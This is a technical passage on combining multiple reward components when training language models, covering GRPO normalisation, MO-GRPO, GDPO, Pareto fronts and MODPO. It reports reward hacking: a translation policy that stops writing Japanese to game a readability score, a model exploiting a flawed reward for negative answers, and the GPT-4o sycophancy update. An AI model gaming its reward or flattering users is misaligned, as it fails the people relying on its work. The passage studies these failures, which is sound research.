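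Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this influence as the correlation between a component and the advantage. Let R be the sum of components R1 to RK, with any weights already multiplied in. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of component i and σ that of the total. The advantage is A = (R − mean(R)) / σ, so

Cov(R_i, A) = Cov(R_i, R) / σ = (σ_i² + X_i) / σ

where X_i is the sum of component i's covariances with the other components. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by σ_i gives the correlation:

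Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i · σ)

For uncorrelated components X_i is zero, and the correlation is just σ_i / σ. Influence is then proportional to standard deviation. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first component barely affects the update, although both have the same stated weight. (The formula is exact for very large groups. In a small group, the values vary from one sample to the next.)

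When the weights are written separately from the scores, an objective's influence is proportional to w_i · σ_i, its weight times the standard deviation of its scores within a group. For example, if correctness has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and brevity has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the products are 0.04 and 0.08. Brevity then has twice the influence of correctness, even though the weights favour correctness four to one.

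When components conflict, the effective weight can be negative. In the group of four painkiller responses, the advantage has correlations of 0.80 with helpfulness, −0.13 with harmlessness and 0.32 with honesty. Harmlessness has a larger weight than honesty (0.3 against 0.2), yet on balance the update slightly favors less harmless responses. The refusal is the most harmless response but also by far the least helpful, so training lowers its probability the most.

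Unequal influence is appropriate when the scores are on the scale the designer intended, because a component that varies a lot then offers a lot to gain and should count for more. It becomes a problem when the spread comes from an arbitrary scale or from noise. In their simplest experiment, Ichihara and colleagues had a policy choose among 50 options with three reward components. All three depended on the same underlying value of each option, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 (they also subtracted a tenth of the first component from the second). The third component was a nearly perfect guide to the best option, but GRPO improved slowly or not at all on the two less noisy components because the noise in the first dominated the total.

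Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each component within the group before adding:

A = (R1 − mean(R1)) / σ_1 + ... + (RK − mean(RK)) / σ_K

If the components are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. Multiplying a component by ten no longer changes anything. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total, as DeepSeek-AI did for V3.2, doesn't help with this problem, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

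### The translation policy that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues then trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward gave equal weight to BLEURT, an automatic score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, a measure of how easy a Japanese text is to read. But across the test texts, the readability scores varied roughly two to three and a half times as much as the accuracy scores. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate the translations on accuracy and readability together. The results for two of the models were as follows.

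| Model and training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, original | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama, original | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it returned a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The same problem appeared in translation into Chinese, where the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO. After MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6%.

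The failure happened only because two faults combined. The readability score gave high marks to text in the wrong language, and its spread gave it most of the influence. Fixing either fault was largely enough. Adding a heavy penalty for output that wasn't Chinese reduced GRPO's share of such output to 1.2%, and the judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's in 71.5% of cases, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Dividing each component by a fixed standard deviation, estimated beforehand on older data, also prevented the failure in Japanese, so standardising within each group wasn't essential, though a fixed value may suit some kinds of text badly.

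When two objectives conflict, giving them equal influence can keep either from improving much. In an instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favours long answers with a component that rewards staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81, but its length score fell. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, with the reward-model score ending at 5.51 and the length score rising from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when two important objectives conflict. A designer might disagree, but MO-GRPO as tested had no weights for favouring one objective over the other.

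### Different scores with the same advantage

Standardising the total also discards information about how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues show this with two responses and two components that are each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. The better response gets the same advantage in the first two cases, although it satisfies one component in the first and both in the second.

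GDPO, their alternative, standardises each component separately, much as MO-GRPO does, but then applies the designer's weights:

A = w1·A1 + ... + wK·AK

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as the designer adds components. Before that step, with equal weights, a response that wins on only one component gets an advantage of 0.71, and one that wins on both gets 1.41.

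In the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy against GRPO's 30.2%, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time against 76.3%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but the policy trained this way used the correct format 0% of the time.

The second task rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of no more than 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME, a difficult competition, and 91.5% of its responses were too long. Training with GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%, while training with GRPO reduced it to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO's advantage was smaller elsewhere. For a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five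 mathematics benchmarks. In a coding task with three reward components, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

Separate standardisation changes the meaning of a weight. In a plain sum, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make one point of the first component worth four points of the second. In GDPO, they make one standard deviation of the first worth four of the second, and standard deviations differ from prompt to prompt. In the painkiller group, the stated weights made a point of honesty worth 0.4 points of helpfulness. Separate standardisation raises this to 0.64 because the honesty scores are closer together. The designer's weights had made the frank and overconfident responses equal, but now the frank one gets an advantage of 0.37 and the overconfident one 0.20, before any rescaling across the batch. The advantage of the response that gives the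 dose without a warning rises from 0 to 0.04. These changes may be an improvement on the plain sum.

Stated weights can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of length from 1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points under either method. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute the small effect to the difference in difficulty between the two components, since a policy tends to optimize the easier one first, almost regardless of its weight.

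### A weight of 0.001 that acts like 0.5

GRPO can also erase a weight completely. Suppose a policy samples eight responses to a hard problem. None is correct, and two are brief. Correctness adds nothing to any total, so with a weight of w on brevity the two brief responses score w and the other six score 0. The mean is w/4. The standard deviation, dividing by eight, is

√(0.25 × 0.75) · w = 0.433w

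Each brief response therefore has an advantage of

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

and w cancels. The brief responses get 1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. (Dividing by seven under the root, as in the painkiller table, gives 1.62, again for any weight.) In general, if K of n responses are brief and none is correct, each brief one gets √((n − K)/K). Some software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this reduces the advantage noticeably only when w is nearly as small as the constant.

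The calculation would change if even one of the six longer responses had been correct, assuming the weights of correctness and brevity add up to 1.

| Group of eight | Brevity weight | Correct, long | Wrong, brief | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, two brief | 0.5 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| None correct, two brief | 0.001 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct, two brief | 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
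| One correct, two brief | 0.001 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If a group contains a correct response, the small weight keeps the effect of brevity small, as the designer intended, but if every response is wrong, the policy can learn only from brevity. The effective weight of brevity over a training run therefore depends on how many prompts are too hard for the policy. The designer doesn't set that number in the reward, and it changes as the policy learns.

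*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this cancellation and works out its consequences in a simplified model. A policy can pursue correctness or an easier auxiliary component, but no response achieves both. If attempts at correctness succeed at least 75% of the time, the policy ends up pursuing correctness as long as the auxiliary weight is below the correctness weight. At a success rate of 50%, the auxiliary weight has to stay below 0.52 or 0.29 times the correctness weight, depending on the starting policy. At 20%, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the correctness weight is too high.

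Their training runs also suggest that a weight that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems, with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on a deliberately flawed component that rewarded any negative final answer. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of test problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it solved when trained on correctness alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone, and almost all of its answers were negative.

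Applying the weights after standardising each component, as GDPO does, avoids the cancellation. In the group with no correct response, brevity would contribute 0.87 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.0017 at a weight of 0.001. Not dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the weight's effect, giving advantages of 0.375 and 0.00075, but Liu and colleagues' policy never learned the format when they made that change.

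### The April 2025 sycophancy update

A component can lose influence even if its weight stays the same, because its influence also depends on the rest of the sum. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it and published a longer explanation on 2 May (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had until then limited sycophancy.

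The correlation formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a reward has two uncorrelated components, a primary one and one other, each with a weighted standard deviation of 1. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. If the designer adds a third uncorrelated component with a weighted standard deviation of 2, the primary component's correlation falls to 1/√6, or 0.41, even though its weight hasn't changed. The correlation falls further if the new component rewards the behaviour that the primary one penalises.

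This reading of the episode is plausible but not demonstrated. OpenAI said only that the changes "may have played a part", and new data and memory could have contributed independently of the reward. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, expert testers had warned OpenAI about the model's behaviour before the launch, but the company released the update anyway.

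## The Pareto front and what a weighted sum can reach

Even if each weight has exactly the influence a designer intends, there may still be policies she would like that no choice of weights will give her. Many papers state this as a proven fact about weighted sums, but whether it holds for language models depends on which policies count as available.

### Dominance and the front

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. With J_i(π) for the average score of policy π on component i, π dominates π′ if

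J_i(π) ≥ J_i(π′) for every i, and J_i(π) > J_i(π′) for at least one i.

A designer who wants more of every component has no reason to pick a dominated policy. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A policy on the front can gain on one component only by losing on another.

Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, such as one that scores (0.9, 0.2) and one that scores (0.2, 0.9), while a weighted sum ranks every pair. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest sum is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. It is harder to determine whether every policy on the front has the highest sum for some choice of weights.

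Each policy can be plotted as a point, with one axis per component. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape that contains them all and also contains the straight line between any two points in the shape. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum on the edge of this shape. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses "convex hull" more narrowly, for the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some weights. A policy can be on the Pareto front without belonging to that set.

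### A policy that no weights select

Three hypothetical policies are scored on two reward components, helpfulness and harmlessness. Policy A answers every request in full, B gives cautious partial answers, and C refuses nearly everything.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9w |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.9w |

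All three are on the front, since each beats either of the others on one component and loses on the other. But B never has the highest weighted score. It scores 0.5 whatever the weights, while A scores at least 0.55 if w is 0.5 or more, and C does if w is 0.5 or less. A designer who finds that C refuses too much and raises the weight on helpfulness will see no change until w passes 0.5, and then she gets A.

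The line from A to C passes through (0.55, 0.55), and B lies just below it, in a dent in the front. If B scored 0.6 on both components, it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.44 and 0.56.

Engineers had run into such problems by 1997, when Das and Dennis published *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. They examined the standard technique of tracing the front by solving the same problem with many different weights. Even when the front has no dents, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced solutions. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) extended the criticism to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, arguing that the common use of scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" for finding policies on the front. A widely used survey by Roijers, Vamplew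 and colleagues (2013) was among the works that assumed the set of achievable scores was irregular in shape, so that weights would miss some of the front.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim in the context of language models, saying that linear scalarization "cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto frontier". That's true of any such region, but the paper doesn't show that a language model's front has one.

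### Tossing a coin between the extremes

A fourth policy could toss a coin for each prompt and respond as A would on heads and as C would on tails. Its average scores are (0.55, 0.55), so it dominates B. Once a designer allows this policy, B is no longer on the front, and each policy that remains there maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

A language model can do this without a separate coin because it already picks its responses at random. Its average score on component i is

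J_i(π) = average over prompts x of Σ_y π(y|x) · r_i(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The probabilities enter only as multipliers. If a policy gives every response the average of the probabilities that A and C give it, its scores are therefore the averages of theirs. Other proportions give every other point on the line between A and C, and the same is true for any two policies. The set of achievable scores therefore has no dents.

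In a task with many steps, a robot that tosses a new coin at each step to choose between two plans may carry out half of one and half of the other, and its score may be nowhere near the midpoint between the two plans' scores. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of expected rewards is still convex for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. One proof uses the amount of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Linear equations define which allocations of time are possible, so the set of allocations is convex, and expected reward is a linear function of the allocation. Every policy on the front therefore maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights.

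*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the front lies on the polytope's boundary.

An example from Lu and colleagues' paper shows why earlier researchers could believe the opposite. A system has two states, with two actions available in each. In state 1 the actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in state 2 they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). After either action, the system is equally likely to stay or to switch states, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Four policies never randomise, and their expected totals from state 1 are as follows.

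| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Expected totals | Weight on the first component that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | (4, 8.5) | Below 1/6 |
| First | First | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| Second | First | (12.5, 2) | Above 1/2 |
| Second | Second | (10, 2.5) | None |

None of the four dominates another, but no weights select the last one, which corresponds to B. A policy that takes the first action with probability 5/12 in state 1 and always takes the first action in state 2 earns (10, 4.5) and dominates it.

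Weighted sums can provably miss part of the front if policies must be deterministic, but not if they may randomise freely. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Lu and colleagues, Vamplew's group had already found in 2008 and 2009 that mixtures of deterministic policies give a convex set. The newer result extends this to the kind of policy that modern algorithms train.

### Reachable in theory, hard to hit in practice

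The theorem does not guarantee that training on a weighted sum will produce the coin toss. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two tie for the highest sum, 0.55, so maximizing the sum does not single out the coin toss. At any other weight, either A or C alone has the highest sum.

Lu and colleagues give two reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums find so few of the policies on the front. The first is that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope, and the few that don't are impossible to hit exactly. The second is that most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies, which rules out nearly all of the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared algorithms in environments with discrete actions and report that scalarisation often approximates the front poorly. This doesn't contradict the theorem,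 because an algorithm can approximate the front poorly even when the front has no dents.

To fix this, Lu and colleagues add a term to the reward that favours randomness, such as the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. This rounds off the corners, so that each choice of weights has a single best outcome and a small change in the weights moves that outcome only a little. On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm did better than earlier methods that also used weighted sums. Making the term too strong lowered performance, because the policy was then optimising something too far from the original rewards.

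The KL penalty has much the same effect in language-model training. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that varying the weights covers the entire front in finite tasks with a KL penalty. They subtract the penalty from each component before comparing policies, so their front consists of penalised scores.

The three policies can illustrate this if each stands for a single response to one prompt. Say the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3 and β is 0.1. The best policy gives a response with weighted sum R a probability proportional to e^(R/β), with these results:

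| Weight on helpfulness | Best choice without a penalty | Chance of A, B, C with the penalty | Average scores with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, C or any mixture | 38%, 23%, 38% | (0.54, 0.54) |
| 0.6 | A | 71%, 17%, 12% | (0.81, 0.28) |
| 0.7 | A | 89%, 9%, 2% | (0.93, 0.16) |
| 0.9 | A | 98%, 2%, 0% | (0.99, 0.11) |

The change from C to A is now continuous instead of a jump, but it is still steep. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.27 to average helpfulness, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.06. Das and Dennis described this unevenness. Jiang and colleagues measure how fast the scores change with the weight, and use this to choose weights that space the policies evenly.

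The penalty doesn't make the weighted sum favour B. At equal weights, B's probability falls from 33% to 23%. It stays above zero only because the reference policy gave B some probability.

### Policies inside a real network

The older claim may still hold for a particular network. The theorems cover every stochastic policy, but training adjusts the parameters of a single network, which can't represent them all. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes each objective as a function of the network's parameters and describes the resulting problem as typically non-convex. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average the probabilities they give to responses. A small network might be able to imitate A and to imitate C without being able to alternate between them. If so, the set of scores it can achieve may have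 a dent, and weighted sums would miss any policy there.

If this reply is right, a dent is still possible, but the word "provably" isn't justified. Someone who makes the claim about a particular language model would have to show that the model's achievable scores have a dent.

There is also some reason to expect any dents to be shallow. A designer who has trained A and C as separate networks can send each prompt to one of them by coin toss, and the combined system averages (0.55, 0.55) even if neither network could do so alone. A single model that always gives the same response to the same prompt can come close to those averages if it responds like A to half of thousands of similar prompts and like C to the rest.

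Training can also get stuck on a poor policy far from the front, but this happens with a single reward too, so the problem isn't specific to weighted sums.

### Good averages from extreme answers

The coin toss is a strange policy to want, because its average scores look balanced although no single answer is. Half of its answers help with any request, however dangerous, and the other half are refusals.

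Suppose the designer judges each answer by its weaker component. A's and C's answers then score 0.1, and B's score 0.5. The coin toss also scores 0.1, because each of its answers comes from A or C. She therefore prefers B, even though the coin toss dominates it in average scores. The convexity theorem doesn't apply to her choice, because it concerns averages and she cares about individual answers.

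*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example with a single reward component. A policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second earns 5.5 on average.

This is a more serious objection to weighted sums in language-model training than the one about dents. If the three policies stand for three possible responses to a prompt, no weights will make the reward highest for the balanced response. But the designer can replace the weighted sum with another aggregation rule. If she sets the reward of each response to the lower of its two component scores, B earns 0.5 and the others 0.1, and training will favor B. The reward is still one number per response. (Rules of this kind, including thresholds and strict priorities, have costs of their own.)

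### Whether one number can express the intent

Researchers also dispute the broader question of whether a single number is enough. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

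Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that weighted combinations restrict which solutions an agent can find, because the front has dents. They add that some preferences have no scalar form, such as a lexicographic ordering, in which the second component only breaks ties in the first. With a vector of rewards, an agent can also learn about each component separately and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that has only seen the total lacks the information to do so. They also note that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, and don't pursue reproduction as their only goal even if evolution selects for it alone.

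The argument about dents in the Pareto front is much weaker if policies may randomise, as Lu and colleagues later showed. The biological evidence establishes that animals have several drives, but a single reward could produce similar behaviour. The argument from adaptation seems the most useful to a designer, who needs the component scores, not just the total, to see what a policy gave up and try other weights.

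Skalse and Abate turn the question of what a scalar can express into a theorem. In their framework, an objective is any rule that ranks all policies by their average scores J_1 to J_k. They ask when a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action produces the same ranking. Their answer is that it can do so only if the ranking is the one given by some weighted sum of the components. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes four natural objectives:

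- maximising the components in strict order of priority
- maximising the lowest average score
- reaching as many of a set of thresholds as possible
- maximising one component once another has reached a threshold

The three policies show why in the second case. Ranked by the lower of their two average scores, A and C tie at 0.1, while the coin toss between them scores 0.55. If a scalar reward produced this ranking, A and C would have to earn the same average reward, say 3. But the coin toss would then also average 3, tying with A and C and contradicting the ranking. This is true however the reward combines the components.

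The theorem applies to a designer who judges a policy by its averages, so it is consistent with the earlier solution of rewarding each response by its lower component score. That reward gives the coin toss the same score as A and C, which is right for a designer who judges answers one at a time. Both kinds of intent are common. "No answer should be dangerous" concerns single answers, while "refuse at most 2% of harmless requests" concerns an average. When a language model writes one response and receives one reward, a scalar reward can express a preference about single answers however the components combine, but it can express a preference about averages only if a weighted sum of those averages can.

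The theorem also depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one particular policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a scalar is always enough, because it can be 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. In that weaker sense, Silver and his co-authors are right. But a designer who could write down such a reward would already know the best response to every prompt. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

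Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, take a position between the two sides. They accept that a policy's value to the user is ultimately a single quantity, but point out that it is sometimes impossible, undesirable or infeasible to specify that quantity before training. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe the same difficulty for language models. A user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may ask for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, then find that the policy doesn't behave as she intended. They therefore train a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every choice of weights, so that people can choose after seeing the results. The difficulty of choosing weights before seeing results seems a better reason to keep the components separate than the claim that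 weighted sums miss part of the front.

### A policy that games a score can be on the front

Kim and colleagues say that their set of policies represents the trade-offs "measured by the specified reward functions". This qualification applies to every Pareto front. The front contains the policies with the best combinations of scores, but these are the designer's best options only if the scores measure what she cares about.

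In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, the Llama policy that stopped writing Japanese scored 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for readability. The MO-GRPO policy, with 0.66 and 0.69, dominates the original model, but neither of them dominates the policy that stopped writing Japanese. That policy is therefore on the Pareto front of the three, and with equal weights it has the highest sum by a wide margin.

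No mixture of the other two could dominate it either, since neither reaches 0.90 for readability. In general, nothing can dominate a policy that has the highest score on any component, with no ties, however badly it does on the rest. So if a policy exploits a flaw in one score to get a higher value than honest work can, it will always be on the front. To remove the policy, the designer has to correct the faulty score or drop it from the comparison. Adding a component that exposes the trick helps her choose against the policy but leaves it on the front.

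## Training methods that aim for the Pareto front

A designer who doesn't know in advance which trade-off she wants can train several policies and compare them. She can also train one policy with an algorithm designed to improve all the components together, or with one that adjusts the weights during training. Researchers have developed methods of each kind for language models. Many of their papers start from the disputed claim that fixed weights miss part of the front. Even if that claim is wrong, a method can be useful because it may save training runs or avoid needless losses on one component.

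### One policy for each set of weights

The simplest method is to pick several sets of weights, train a policy on each weighted sum, and let someone choose among the finished policies. The number of policies to train grows quickly with the number of reward components. With weights in steps of 0.2, two components require six policies, three require 21, and five require 126.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, make each run cheaper. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses and skips the reinforcement learning stage. DPO uses a fact about the KL penalty. If π is the best policy for a reward R, then

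R(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO adjusts those probabilities to fit people's recorded choices.

With two components, the policy should be optimal for R = w1·r1 + w2·r2, but each set of human choices concerns only one component. Suppose the choices are about helpfulness, r1. Zhou and colleagues first train a reward model for harmlessness, r2. Since r1 = (R − w2·r2) / w1, the probability that people find response a more helpful than response b is

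P(a preferred to b) = σ( (ΔR − w2·Δr2) / w1 )

where Δ means a's value minus b's, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). MODPO trains the policy to make these probabilities match the choices. The only change from DPO, apart from the scaling by w1, is the margin w2·Δr2 / w1.

Suppose the weights are equal and people judge a more helpful than b 73% of the time, so Δr1 is 1. If a is also one point more harmless, ΔR is 1 and the policy should shift probability from b to a. If a is one point less harmless, ΔR is 0 and the policy should keep its original balance between a and b. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness data would favour a by the same amount in both cases.

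Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Overall, MODPO's policies did at least as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on weighted sums, though they were generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Each policy took 4.0 GPU-hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, so a set of six would take about 24 GPU-hours instead of 83.

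In that test, the two reward models that graded the policies had also generated the training labels. When the researchers trained on the original human labels and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO again produced the better front. In a question-answering task, reward models trained on the same data graded the policies. No people compared the responses in any of these tests, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

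### Averaging parameters

Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get many policies in 2023, under the name "rewarded soups". The designer trains one policy for each component and then averages their parameters:

θ = w1·θ1 + w2·θ2

Two training runs then give a policy for any weights, and a user can change the trade-off whenever she likes.

There is a good argument that parameter averaging might work for language models, even though averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β), so the log-probability is linear in R. If we average the log-probabilities of the best policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, we get exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. When fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short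 way from a shared starting point, a network's outputs change almost linearly with its parameters, so averaging the parameters comes close to averaging the log-probabilities. The approximation would break down if training ran for a long time or the two networks had different starting points.

Researchers often use hypervolume to compare sets of policies. With two components, each policy's pair of scores and a fixed reference point, such as (0, 0), form opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. In the earlier example, policies A, with (1.0, 0.1), and C, with (0.1, 1.0), together cover an area of 0.19. Adding B, with (0.5, 0.5), raises this to 0.35, although no weighted sum selects B. A set gains hypervolume by getting closer to the front or by covering more of it. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and on the scale of each score,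 so it can't be compared across tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested parameter averaging in 2026 on three standard control problems and a small language model. They compared it with policies trained on evenly spaced weights and with SURF, their own method for spacing policies evenly along the front. These are the hypervolumes, scaled differently in each row:

| Task | Averaged parameters | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
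|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 3.10 | 1.83 | 3.87 |
| Fishwood | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Mountain Car | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Summaries, language model | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |

In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the policy trades speed against effort. Averaging policies gave poor compromises there. In Deep Sea Treasure, which trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, the averaged policies were almost perfectly spaced but fell short of the Pareto front. They still had a higher hypervolume than the policies with evenly spaced weights, which left large gaps. In Fishwood, the choice of method made no difference.

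The most relevant result comes from a language model, and it is evidence against averaging. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source. Averaging failed, and they suggest that the small model and limited training may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues also tried averaging two DPO-trained policies on the safety task, but MODPO gave better trade-offs under both a weak and a strong KL penalty. The argument from log-probabilities is sound within its limits, but these results give little reason to rely on it without testing the averaged policies.

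### Small portfolios with a guarantee

Kim and colleagues' small portfolio of policies can include a nearly optimal one for any weights because similar weights can share a policy. For example, suppose that scores are never negative and that a policy is the best one for a user who weights helpfulness and another component equally. If a second user gives helpfulness 25% more weight, any policy's weighted sum rises by at most 25%, so the first user's policy still achieves at least 80% of the highest sum available under the new weights. A designer who accepts a looser guarantee can space the policies further apart.

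The guarantee covers only weighted sums. A and C together make a perfect portfolio by this standard, but a user who wants moderate answers would find neither acceptable. The user can still choose the final trade-off, which is an advantage over most algorithms that train a single policy.

### Updates that improve every component

Each reward component has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its average score fastest. Each training step on a weighted sum follows the weighted average of these gradients, which can lower one component even when a step in a different direction would have improved them all. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports such a conflict between a task objective and an alignment objective, where even a heavy fixed weight on alignment failed to suppress harmful behaviour consistently.

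Multiple gradient descent searches for a step that improves every component. It chooses weights c1 to cK, none of them negative and adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise |c1·g1 + ... + cK·gK|²

If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small step in its direction raises every component.

In a toy model with two parameters, two reward components have gradients g1 = (5, 0) and g2 = (−2, 1). Equal weights give the direction (1.5, 0.5). A component's rate of change is the dot product of this direction with its gradient, so the first component rises at a rate of 7.5 and the second falls at a rate of 2.5. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which give the direction (0.1, 0.7). Both components then rise at a rate of 0.5.

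The second component no longer gets worse, but the first improves much more slowly. The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are determined by the lengths and directions of the gradients, not by the designer, so multiplying a component's scores by ten would change them.

### PAMA's closed form

Multiple gradient descent needs a separate gradient for each component, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For ten components and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, put the cost at about a trillion operations per update. Their method, PAMA, replaces the gradients with advantages, of which there is only one per component for each action the policy takes. It minimises

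(c1·A1 + ... + cK·AK)²

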